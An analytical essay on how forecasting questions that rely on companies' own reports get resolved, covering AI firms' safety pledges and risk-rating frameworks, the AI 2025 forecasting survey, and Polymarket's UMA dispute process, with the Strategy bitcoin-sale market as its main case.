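The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted all of the companies' claims as truthful. It rated a commitment "not met or no information provided" if a company said nothing about it. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of these ratings and gaps in submitted reports for the other 34.5%, so none of them came from evidence that a company had broken its word.

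Google's case shows how much the ratings depended on wording. In its website update, Google said in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the center rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google mentioned spending €25 million on media literacy, among other details, and the center rated the same commitment as met.

The center also asked some companies about the White House commitments, although it published ratings only for the elections accord. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming, watermarks and the encryption of customers' data, but not how Amazon protects its own model weights. Google did address the weights in its reply, which the center published with Schrantz's. It said that it keeps its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework, but didn't mention an insider threat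 program. Asking directly therefore added little about the commitment to protect model weights, which has the least public evidence.

Amazon replied 12 days after the deadline and blamed staff absences for the delay. If the center had enforced the deadline, it would have recorded Amazon as not responding for a reason unrelated to the company's safety practices.

More specific questions can get clearer answers. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments mention. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that it didn't specifically test for this, but said it did assess models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own. Wang and colleagues later gave Meta a zero for the range of risks its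 red-teaming covered, citing a lack of evidence of such tests, and in this case the lack of evidence accurately reflected Meta's practice.

An independent researcher told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the company's models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them. The program may have changed between the two assessments, or the researchers may have read its rules differently.

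### The Seoul commitments and newer scorings

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain the level at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable and what it would do if a model reached or passed that level.

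These commitments handle secrecy better than the White House ones. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out their pledges, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as their governments. A company can therefore have a legitimate reason not to describe its security measures publicly, but an outsider can't tell whether it is using the exception properly.

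Checking whether a company published a framework is easy, because publication is the promised conduct. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 companies as not having published one. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six companies with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. It separately lists two borderline cases, IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including these two brings the total to eight. But even a complete framework doesn't show that a company follows it.

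*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is designed to score companies only on what they disclose, using 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The 13 companies averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI cautions that the criteria changed between the two editions. But some companies did stop publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

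IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, which had the best score on the White House commitments, was in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM scored zero for protecting model weights in the White House scoring and is one of METR's two borderline cases. A company can be very open about its training data and say nothing about its security, so a forecaster can't substitute a high transparency score for evidence that the company keeps its safety promises.

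The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on a mix of conduct and disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some of the 37 indicators use outside tests of the companies' models, so they measure conduct without relying on the companies' word. Others record whether a company published something. For the rest, the institute often has to assume that official reports are truthful. It says it can't assess how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this.

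The institute also sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. Answering supplies evidence and is one of the indicators, though more careful companies may also be more willing to answer. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth to seventh. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so readers can't tell how much of that drop came from the missing answers.

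Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that, like Mistral, release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

### Pledges that changed before they fell due

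All of these scorings compare a company with a fixed set of promises or criteria, but a company can rewrite its own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. One set, called ASL-3, includes a standard for protecting model weights from theft.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. If a forecast question had asked whether Anthropic would meet the standard when it released its next model, the answer could have been No under the old text and Yes under the new one, even with the same security measures in place.

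The condition that triggered the old pledge may never have been met, though. Anthropic described the activation as a precaution and said it wasn't sure the model needed the higher standard.

A larger revision followed on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy. It removed earlier language implying that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report the company's argument that pausing unilaterally would let less responsible developers take the lead.

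Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. The new version kept existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company wouldn't have kept, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

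The experts for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the intolerable level. But the commitments also let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. A question on whether Anthropic would break its own pause commitment during 2026 would have been hard to settle after February, because the company no longer had that commitment.

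Anthropic's old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive as one of Anthropic's own justifications for changing the policy. Forecasts of when a company's model will reach such a threshold often depend on the company's own declaration.

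## A forecasting survey settled by AI companies' own reports

Four questions in the AI 2025 forecasting survey depended on declarations of this kind by OpenAI. AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through the organizers' newsletter and social media accounts, so they weren't typical of AI experts or the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results with the organizers.

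The survey also covered five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem. The polling firm Gallup measured that share, so no AI company was involved in producing the figure. The median forecast was still about three times too high, at 2% when the actual share was 0.6%. A bad forecast therefore doesn't by itself show that a subject has distorted the evidence.

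### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for tracking whether its models could contribute to catastrophes. The 2023 version, which was in force during the survey, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (such as a model's ability to avoid being shut down), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. The survey asked about the ratings before safeguards, which OpenAI calls pre-mitigation scores.

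*GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on an earlier model, describes how the ratings worked. After OpenAI tested the model, its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended rating it borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. The highest of the four ratings became the overall rating. OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, but said it would not release one rated High until safeguards had brought the rating down to Medium.

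Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy that the organizers posted for forecasters there, preserves the wording of the CBRN question. The question asks whether OpenAI will have reported a system with a pre-mitigation score of High or higher by the end of 2025. The other three questions have the same form, so all four are confirmation-based. If a model had a dangerous ability that OpenAI missed or chose not to report, the answer would be No. OpenAI also defined the levels, ran the tests and decided when to publish.

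| Category | Rating needed for a Yes | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Annulled |

The two published accounts of the survey give different starting ratings for OpenAI's models. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the organizers' progress update from May, lists OpenAI's o1-preview model as Medium for cybersecurity and Low for CBRN. Epoch AI lists the reverse, which fits the survey questions better. The organizers wanted to know whether ratings would exceed those of o1-preview, so they would have had no reason to ask whether a model would reach Medium in cybersecurity if one already had. OpenAI also rated the full o1 model Medium for biological and chemical risks, according to *The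 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). The organizers probably swapped the two ratings by mistake in the May update.

### A new framework partway through the year

On April 15, 2025, less than three months after the survey closed, OpenAI replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological risks became a "research category," which OpenAI studies but doesn't track as closely. OpenAI also split model autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category.

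OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the company's recent models had already reached Medium in this category, one level below a rating that would have restricted their release.

That timing looks suspicious, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid a High rating. The new framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual changes in public opinion might reasonably fail that test. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were split on the changes as a whole, with some praising the clearer categories. Because the category is gone, nobody can check the forecast that gave a High rating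 on persuasion a 40% chance.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought back a related category, "harmful manipulation," in a separate governance framework published to show how it complies with new rules in California and the European Union. A company may find it harder to drop a category that a regulator expects. But the framework came too late for the survey, and a rating under it wouldn't necessarily mean the same as a High on the old scale.

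The new framework also ended the distinction between Low and Medium, which two more questions depended on. Both had already resolved Yes, because before the switch OpenAI had rated Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, Medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model Medium for autonomy. If OpenAI had changed the framework in January instead of April, the organizers might have had no Medium ratings to look for.

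### How the CBRN question became a Yes

In their May update, Binksmith and colleagues said they wouldn't be able to resolve the CBRN question either, because the new framework tracks this risk differently. They planned to mark it ambiguous. By the time Epoch AI published the results, the question had resolved Yes.

Epoch AI's reason is that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar," meaning the old definition of High. A model could meet that definition by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or by helping enough that anyone with basic training in a relevant field could create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 qualified in the second way.

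This describes what the model can do, while the question was about what OpenAI reports. The organizers presumably treated a High rating on the new scale as equivalent to one on the old scale. That seems fair, because a model that meets the new definition of High would almost certainly have met the old one. The new definition closely resembles the second half of the old one. It requires that a model help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

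The reverse isn't true, because a model that only helped people build a radiological weapon could have been High on the old scale but wouldn't be on the new one. If OpenAI had reported no High rating by December, the organizers would have had a weaker case for a No than they had for a Yes, and might well have annulled the question as planned. So after April, the question was partly of the kind Metaculus warns about, which can realistically end only as Yes or annulled.

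The decision to count the question makes a large difference to the forecasters' record. On the Brier score, the median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy average 0.14. The 30% forecast for CBRN scores 0.49, and including it raises the average to 0.26. Anyone could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. (The survey's leaderboard used a different scoring method.)

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of these decisions and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Some of his colleagues competed under their own names, and one finished 10th out of 413. Nothing suggests that he favored them, but a resolver with no colleagues among the contestants would have been safer for questions that needed this much judgment.

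### Did companies hide dangerous abilities?

One of the survey's benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents expected companies to keep quiet about dangerous abilities because a high score might bring unwelcome scrutiny. The median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%. Anthropic voluntarily published that score, which its model Claude Opus 4.5 achieved by solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran.

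Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and concluded that many respondents had overestimated companies' reluctance to report. It also found that some had argued that the benchmark was hard without looking at how fast scores were rising.

The organizers' own materials may be a third cause, because they listed the best score so far as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, from 35% to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, which would have closed half of the gap between the forecast and the result.

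Unpublished scores were also unlikely to affect the Cybench question, because it was about the best score by any company. If four companies each have a model that can reach 82%, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing its score, the chance that at least one does is 94%. The questions about risk levels depended on OpenAI alone, so its silence could change how they resolved.

Epoch AI thinks suspicion of OpenAI only slightly explains why forecasts on the CBRN question were too low. That suspicion would have lowered forecasts in every risk category, but the median respondent correctly thought a higher rating was more likely than not in cybersecurity and autonomy. Epoch AI thinks respondents made a bigger mistake by underestimating how much models could help people with little training. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. Epoch AI agrees,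 but a model could also reach High by helping novices. Another study found that expert forecasters and biologists had made a similar mistake.

The median forecast doesn't show which of these explanations applies. As with the van pledge, 30% could mean a 30% chance that a model reached High, with OpenAI certain to report it, or a 50% chance that a model reached High, with a 60% chance that OpenAI would report it. Telling these apart would have required separate survey questions about the ability and the report.

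OpenAI's reports do count against the most suspicious view of the company, which is that it was determined to hide its models' biological capabilities. Even before the new framework, OpenAI warned in its report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to cross the High threshold soon.

Still, this is weak evidence of candor in general. Two of the three Yes resolutions came from Medium ratings, which didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing a model. Only the High rating for CBRN restricted release, since both versions of the framework require safeguards first at that level. A High rating may also be somewhat appealing because it advertises a model as powerful. And OpenAI's reporting rate can't be measured from the survey, because nobody outside the company knows how often it found a dangerous ability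 and said nothing.

OpenAI's management also makes the final decision on the safeguards a rating should trigger. Under the new framework, it can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees its decisions. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict a High rating without predicting how OpenAI will respond to it.

### A benchmark that OpenAI commissioned

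FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI created it, but OpenAI, one of the main competitors on the test, commissioned it and has access to all the problems and solutions except a holdout set of 50.

A company in that position could train a model on the solutions. It could also gain a smaller advantage without meaning to, for example by choosing whichever version of a model did best on the problems. Neither account of the survey contains evidence that OpenAI did either.

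The 50 held-out problems allow a rough check, because a model that does much worse on them than on the rest has probably benefited from exposure to the rest. But a score of 40% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison would expose a model that had memorized most of the answers, but it could easily miss an advantage of 5 points.

OpenAI's announcements also influenced the forecasts themselves. When the survey opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25%, already above the median forecast to that point for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, which turned out to be somewhat too high. The organizers listed o3's score as 24% and marked it unconfirmed because they were unsure how much OpenAI had spent on computing to get it.

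When Epoch AI ran its own tests of o3, the highest score was 18.7%. The gap between this and OpenAI's higher score shows how much a result can depend on who runs the test. It doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, because different amounts of computing or a different version of the model could explain it. The organizers resolved the question with Epoch AI's results, in which the best score was 40.7%, almost exactly the median forecast of 40%. If they had used a company's own score, and it had been higher by the same proportion as OpenAI's was for o3, it would have been above 50% and the forecast would have looked too low.

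The organizers, Binksmith and colleagues, also rejected OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. They understood this to be the best of five attempts and accepted only results from a single attempt. They reasoned that a programmer fixing real software can't check several attempts against the hidden tests and keep the best one. The organizers, not OpenAI, therefore decided what counted as success, although OpenAI still ran the test.

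### Revenue in leaks and in securities filings

Respondents underestimated the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the question resolved at $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained it, the lowest share for any question in the survey with such ranges.

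An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss. The organizers gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given roughly $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth.

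All three companies were private, so no regulator required them to publish their revenue. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) therefore asked about "publicly reported" figures. According to Manifold's *Will Anthropic's revenue run rate overtake OpenAI's in 2026*, both companies regularly disclose or leak these numbers to the press. A company that is raising money has a reason to leak them after a good month. It can also decide what to count, such as whether to include a partner's share of a sale.

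The subject of a forecast can even change what the question means without intending to. During 2025, xAI acquired the social network X, whose advertising revenue was irrelevant to the question, so the organizers announced that they would estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone. This was sensible, but it meant the final total included a figure that no company had reported.

Securities filings are a better resolution source, and by 2026 forecasters could use them for some of these companies. Anthropic began to disclose its revenue in filings as it prepared to go public. In the United States, investors can sue over materially false statements in these filings, and the people who sign them can be personally liable. Lying to private investors is also illegal, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a number that a newspaper attributes to an unnamed source. Filings also follow a fixed schedule,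 so a company can't wait for a good month before reporting its revenue.

Liability makes a reported figure more trustworthy, but the figure may still not measure what a forecaster wanted to know. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which reported $2.56 billion in revenue for its AI segment in the second quarter of 2026, or $10.2 billion annualized, according to FutureSearch's *Will SpaceX's combined AI segment (xAI/Grok plus Cursor/Anysphere) reach at least $10B*. But about $1.6 billion of the quarter's revenue was new income from contracts to lease computing power to others. The organizers had limited their question to AI-only companies because they wanted to measure the economic value of AI models. Most of the segment's revenue is a poor measure of that value, even if every figure in the filing is correct.

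### Changes in the 2026 survey

The organizers ran the survey again for 2026. The topics they announced were benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people do things) and public opinion, but not OpenAI's risk levels.

Some of the new questions rely on outside organizations. A play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, copies one of them. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports on an index combining 37 benchmarks. Another question is how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

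The new rules also cover changes in the source, which the 2025 questions about OpenAI apparently did not. If Epoch AI revises its index in a way that changes what the scores mean, the resolver can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. If METR replaces its set of tasks with a comparable one, the new set counts. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the resolver can also include a model that was released in 2026 but not tested by METR until after the year ended. A model's progress can therefore still count if the test is late, whereas a late announcement can leave progress uncounted when a question requires confirmation by the deadline.

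An independent source can still affect the answer. One trader noticed that METR had revised its figures for late 2025 upward, which would make progress during 2026 look slower. Another worked out that if METR stopped publishing, the rule would use the last seven record-setting models and give a doubling time of 3.7 months, however fast newer models were improving.

The survey still includes revenue, so its organizers depend on companies for part of the evidence. Lifland also kept the final say over both questions. The rules now explicitly allow him to use his judgment when a source changes. This is more honest than pretending the wording covers everything, but forecasters have to predict his decisions as well as AI progress.

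## Disputes on prediction markets

When Lifland decides how a survey question came out, respondents move up or down a leaderboard. On Polymarket, these decisions determine who gets paid, and anonymous strangers sometimes make them. Some disputes there are only about the meaning of a word. Others arise because the market's subject published its evidence late or published figures that people didn't believe.

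### How Polymarket and Kalshi settle questions

Since 2022, Polymarket has used an oracle run by UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on contested answers. UMA calls the oracle "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. As Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm, and The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describe it, the process has up to four steps:

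1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, which was about $750 in the Strategy dispute described below.
2. Other people have a limited time to challenge the answer. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back.
3. A challenger posts a bond of the same size. Someone then makes a new proposal, which people can challenge in the same way.
4. After a second challenge, UMA's token holders vote. People with more tokens have more votes, and the vote takes two to four days.

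Voters look only at answers that somebody is willing to bet against, which saves effort. According to UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024), its oracle had settled over 22,000 questions by September 2024, and people had disputed 1.67% of the answers, or about 370.

The $750 bond is small compared with the sums in a large market. Suppose a trader would gain $7,500 if a false answer went through and lose the bond if someone successfully challenged it. Proposing the false answer is profitable on average if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of getting through. Traders on the other side will almost certainly object when millions of dollars are at stake, but they may not be watching a small market. Even an attentive challenger needs evidence, which the subject may be withholding.

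UMA describes its voters as "reasonable strangers" without a direct stake in the outcome. Each is supposed to look for the answer the others will find reasonable, which game theorists call a Schelling point. On a plain factual question, that answer is usually the truth. When the facts or the rules are unclear, it may just be the most prominent answer.

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, is an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. It decides disputes itself, under rules it has filed with the agency. An exchange has interests of its own, such as keeping its biggest customers happy, but traders at least know who made the decision, and a regulator can demand an explanation.

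Polymarket had a legal reason to hand disputes to UMA. Chepkova (2026) writes in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that this strengthened the company's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. Polymarket now also owns a separate, CFTC-registered exchange in the US, but UMA still settles disputes on its international platform.

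### Strategy's sale of 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for buying bitcoin and keeping it. It owned more than 843,000 bitcoin in May 2026, and its leader, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Polymarket offered a series of markets, each of which would resolve Yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the market's title. Under the rules, the primary sources were information from the company and blockchain data, and the backup was a consensus of credible news reports.

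On Monday, June 1, Strategy disclosed in a securities filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million. This was a tiny part of its holdings, but it was the company's first disclosed sale since December 2022.

The market with the May 31 deadline was still open. Yes shares, which pay $1 if the answer is Yes, jumped from about 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought roughly 700,000 of them at around 76 cents, for a total of about $532,000. He considered this a free profit because he expected the shares to pay about $700,000.

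At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note to the market's page saying that none of the named sources had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify." Yes shares fell below 1 cent within seconds. They recovered slightly during the dispute, when The Defiant reported them at 12 cents.

People proposed No twice, and challengers disputed it both times. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) puts the first proposal before anyone had noticed the filing, while Galaxy puts it after Polymarket's note. The token holders finished voting on June 3, with 98.6% of the voting power for No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

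The markets with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved Yes without a dispute. Anyone who uses Polymarket's record to date the sale will therefore wrongly conclude that Strategy first sold in June.

### The case for Yes

The wording of the rules supported a Yes. It required that Strategy sell bitcoin by the deadline, but didn't say when the sale had to become known. The rules also named the company's information as a primary source, and the company's filing dated the sale to May. In the terms used here, the question was event-based, but Polymarket treated it as confirmation-based in its note.

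The confirmation-based reading can also exclude a sale that the company discloses promptly. May 31 was a Sunday, and the filing that covered the last week of May came out the next day. Suppose Strategy is equally likely to sell in any of the four weeks before a Sunday deadline and always discloses a sale on the following Monday. A sale in the fourth week would then never count, so the reporting rate would be at most 75%, even though the company disclosed every sale.

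Blockchain data alone could not have supplied the missing evidence, because it shows that coins moved between addresses but not whether their owner sold them. Outsiders who spotted the transfer would still have needed the company, or a very well-informed reporter, to explain it.

Galaxy argues that everyone who bought Yes had predicted correctly, and calls Polymarket's note a retroactive rule change. It discloses that it held Yes shares, so it stood to gain if people accepted this argument. But its main facts match the other accounts, and Protos also read the rules as referring to the date of the sale.

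Galaxy's claim about Yes buyers fits some of them better than others. A trader known as "Surprised-Legacy" bet $19,610 at about 11 cents a share, for a possible payout of about $200,000. If he placed that bet before the filing, he predicted an unlikely event. The trader who paid 76 cents after the filing already knew about the sale, so he was predicting how Polymarket and UMA would read the rules.

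### The case for No

Anyone who checked the named sources at midnight on May 31 would have found no sale, so the public evidence supported only No. A market also needs a cutoff for evidence, and the deadline is an obvious choice. If Strategy had revealed in August that it had sold bitcoin in May, Polymarket could hardly have taken back the money it had already paid out.

This argument is weaker because the market hadn't paid out when the filing appeared. People were still trading, so accepting the evidence wouldn't have required Polymarket to reverse anything. The rules had no cutoff for evidence, though they could have set one a few days after the deadline.

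Experienced traders may have expected a No anyway, because UMA's voters rely partly on how they settled earlier disputes. Galaxy notes that these precedents are in community archives and Discord threads that most traders have never seen. Following precedent therefore protects traders who know it and disadvantages those who read only the rules on the market's page.

Yes shares traded at 80 cents before Polymarket's note, although nobody by then disputed that the sale had taken place in May. If everyone had expected an event-based resolution, the shares should have traded close to $1. The lower price suggests that traders saw roughly a one in five chance that the question would resolve against what had happened.

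The later markets don't help to decide between the two readings:

| Deadline | Answer if the sale date counts | Answer if the confirmation date counts | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | Yes | No | No |
| June 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original wording does help, and it favors Yes.

### What the vote shows

Polymarket had told voters how to read the rules before the vote, so the 98.6% result for No may not reflect their own view of the correct answer. Polymarket's notes are officially only "additional context" for voters to consider, but according to Galaxy, voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one. A trader called "willo2," who said he had lost $500,000, explained on X why he expected to lose. He argued that voters had to ratify the outcome, even if they found it ridiculous, because Polymarket had changed the rules.

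The note was also an obvious Schelling point, since a voter who wanted to match the majority could safely assume that the others had read it too. The vote is therefore weak evidence of which reading the holders of 98.6% of the voting power would have chosen without the note.

This makes Polymarket's system more like Kalshi's than it appears. Polymarket effectively decided what the question meant, as an exchange like Kalshi would have done. Such an exchange would also have had to choose between the date of the sale and the date of the filing, and it could have chosen badly, but it would have made the choice under its own name, without a vote that seemed to come from someone else.

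Some of the largest Yes holders accused Polymarket of delaying its note so that well-informed traders could first sell their Yes shares to people reacting to the news. Galaxy reports this accusation but offers no evidence for it. Polymarket's staff may have needed time to notice the filing and agree on a response. Either way, the market stayed open while its most important rule was unclear, and some people lost a lot of money in those hours.

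Strategy itself had more influence over the result than any voter. If it had announced the same sale of 32 bitcoin on May 31 instead of June 1, the market would have resolved to Yes. None of the accounts suggests that the company chose the date with the market in mind.

### How much money was at stake?

The Defiant gives the trading volume of the May 31 market as more than $60 million, while Galaxy gives $301 million. The Defiant's figure is for the single contract. Galaxy doesn't say what its figure includes. It might cover the whole series of markets, or include trades made after The Defiant's article.

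It might also count each share at its $1 face value instead of the price paid. Someone who buys 10,000 shares at 1 cent each spends $100, but the shares have a face value of $10,000. The difference would be large for a market where Yes shares traded at very low prices for days.

Neither figure measures how much people lost. If a share changes hands five times, all five trades add to the volume, but only the last owner holds it when the market resolves. The losses that individual traders reported are easier to interpret. One trader, "0xDinosaur," bought 49,696 Yes shares for about $35,000 and then sent Polymarket a legal notice demanding a review.

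### Who votes in UMA disputes

A few weeks before the Strategy dispute, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain data on UMA's voters. Chepkova reports three main findings:

- At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money riding on the answer.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

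These findings contradict UMA's description of its voters as strangers without a direct stake, at least in some disputes. They don't show how often a conflict of interest changed the result. Some voters with Polymarket accounts may never have traded in the disputed market, and those with a stake may have too few tokens to affect the outcome. But traders can vote from wallets that nobody has linked to their Polymarket accounts, so the true share of disputes with an interested voter could be higher than one in five.

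Earlier data suggested that voting power was less concentrated. The top ten voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the average turnout, according to Dune Analytics figures cited in The Defiant's article on a July 2025 dispute, *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Concentration may have increased since then, or the two analyses may have measured it differently.

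Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the dispute process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected similar accusations during the 2025 dispute, saying there was "no evidence of manipulation of UMA." The Journal's later analysis found conflicts of interest but, as Chepkova describes it, didn't prove that they had decided any particular market.

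A voter known as "Scout" admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he held positions, and UMA.rocks, a group in the UMA community, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He defended the practice to the Journal, saying that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest."

Scout has a point about knowledge, since people who trade in a market have usually read its rules and followed the news, while a disinterested voter gets little for doing the same work. But courts have a similar problem, and they hear from expert witnesses without letting them bet on the verdict. Knowledgeable traders could likewise present evidence without voting on it.

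Large token holders have one reason to be honest, since their tokens would probably lose value if people stopped trusting the oracle. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the bet. In July 2025, all UMA tokens were worth about $95 million, while the market then in dispute had a trading volume of $242 million. Volume overstates how much a dishonest voter could win, but the comparison suggests that UMA's protection weakens as Polymarket's markets grow.

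Disputes are also becoming more common. By mid-May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket markets that year, more than in all of 2025. Growth in the number of markets may explain part of the increase. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit from the summer of 2026 alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation.

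### Disputes over meaning

The July 2025 dispute was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had appeared at a NATO meeting in an outfit that several news outlets called a suit. The first proposed answer was Yes, but after nine days of disputes the market resolved No. UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

A menswear expert told Wired that Zelensky's outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. A definition of "suit" in the original rules would have helped. More disclosure from Zelensky wouldn't have, because traders on both sides had already seen the same photographs.

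More than 57% of the volume, about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should have closed. By then, traders knew what Zelensky had worn and were betting on how UMA would classify it.

In a similar dispute in June 2026, traders in a market on a peace deal with Iran disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

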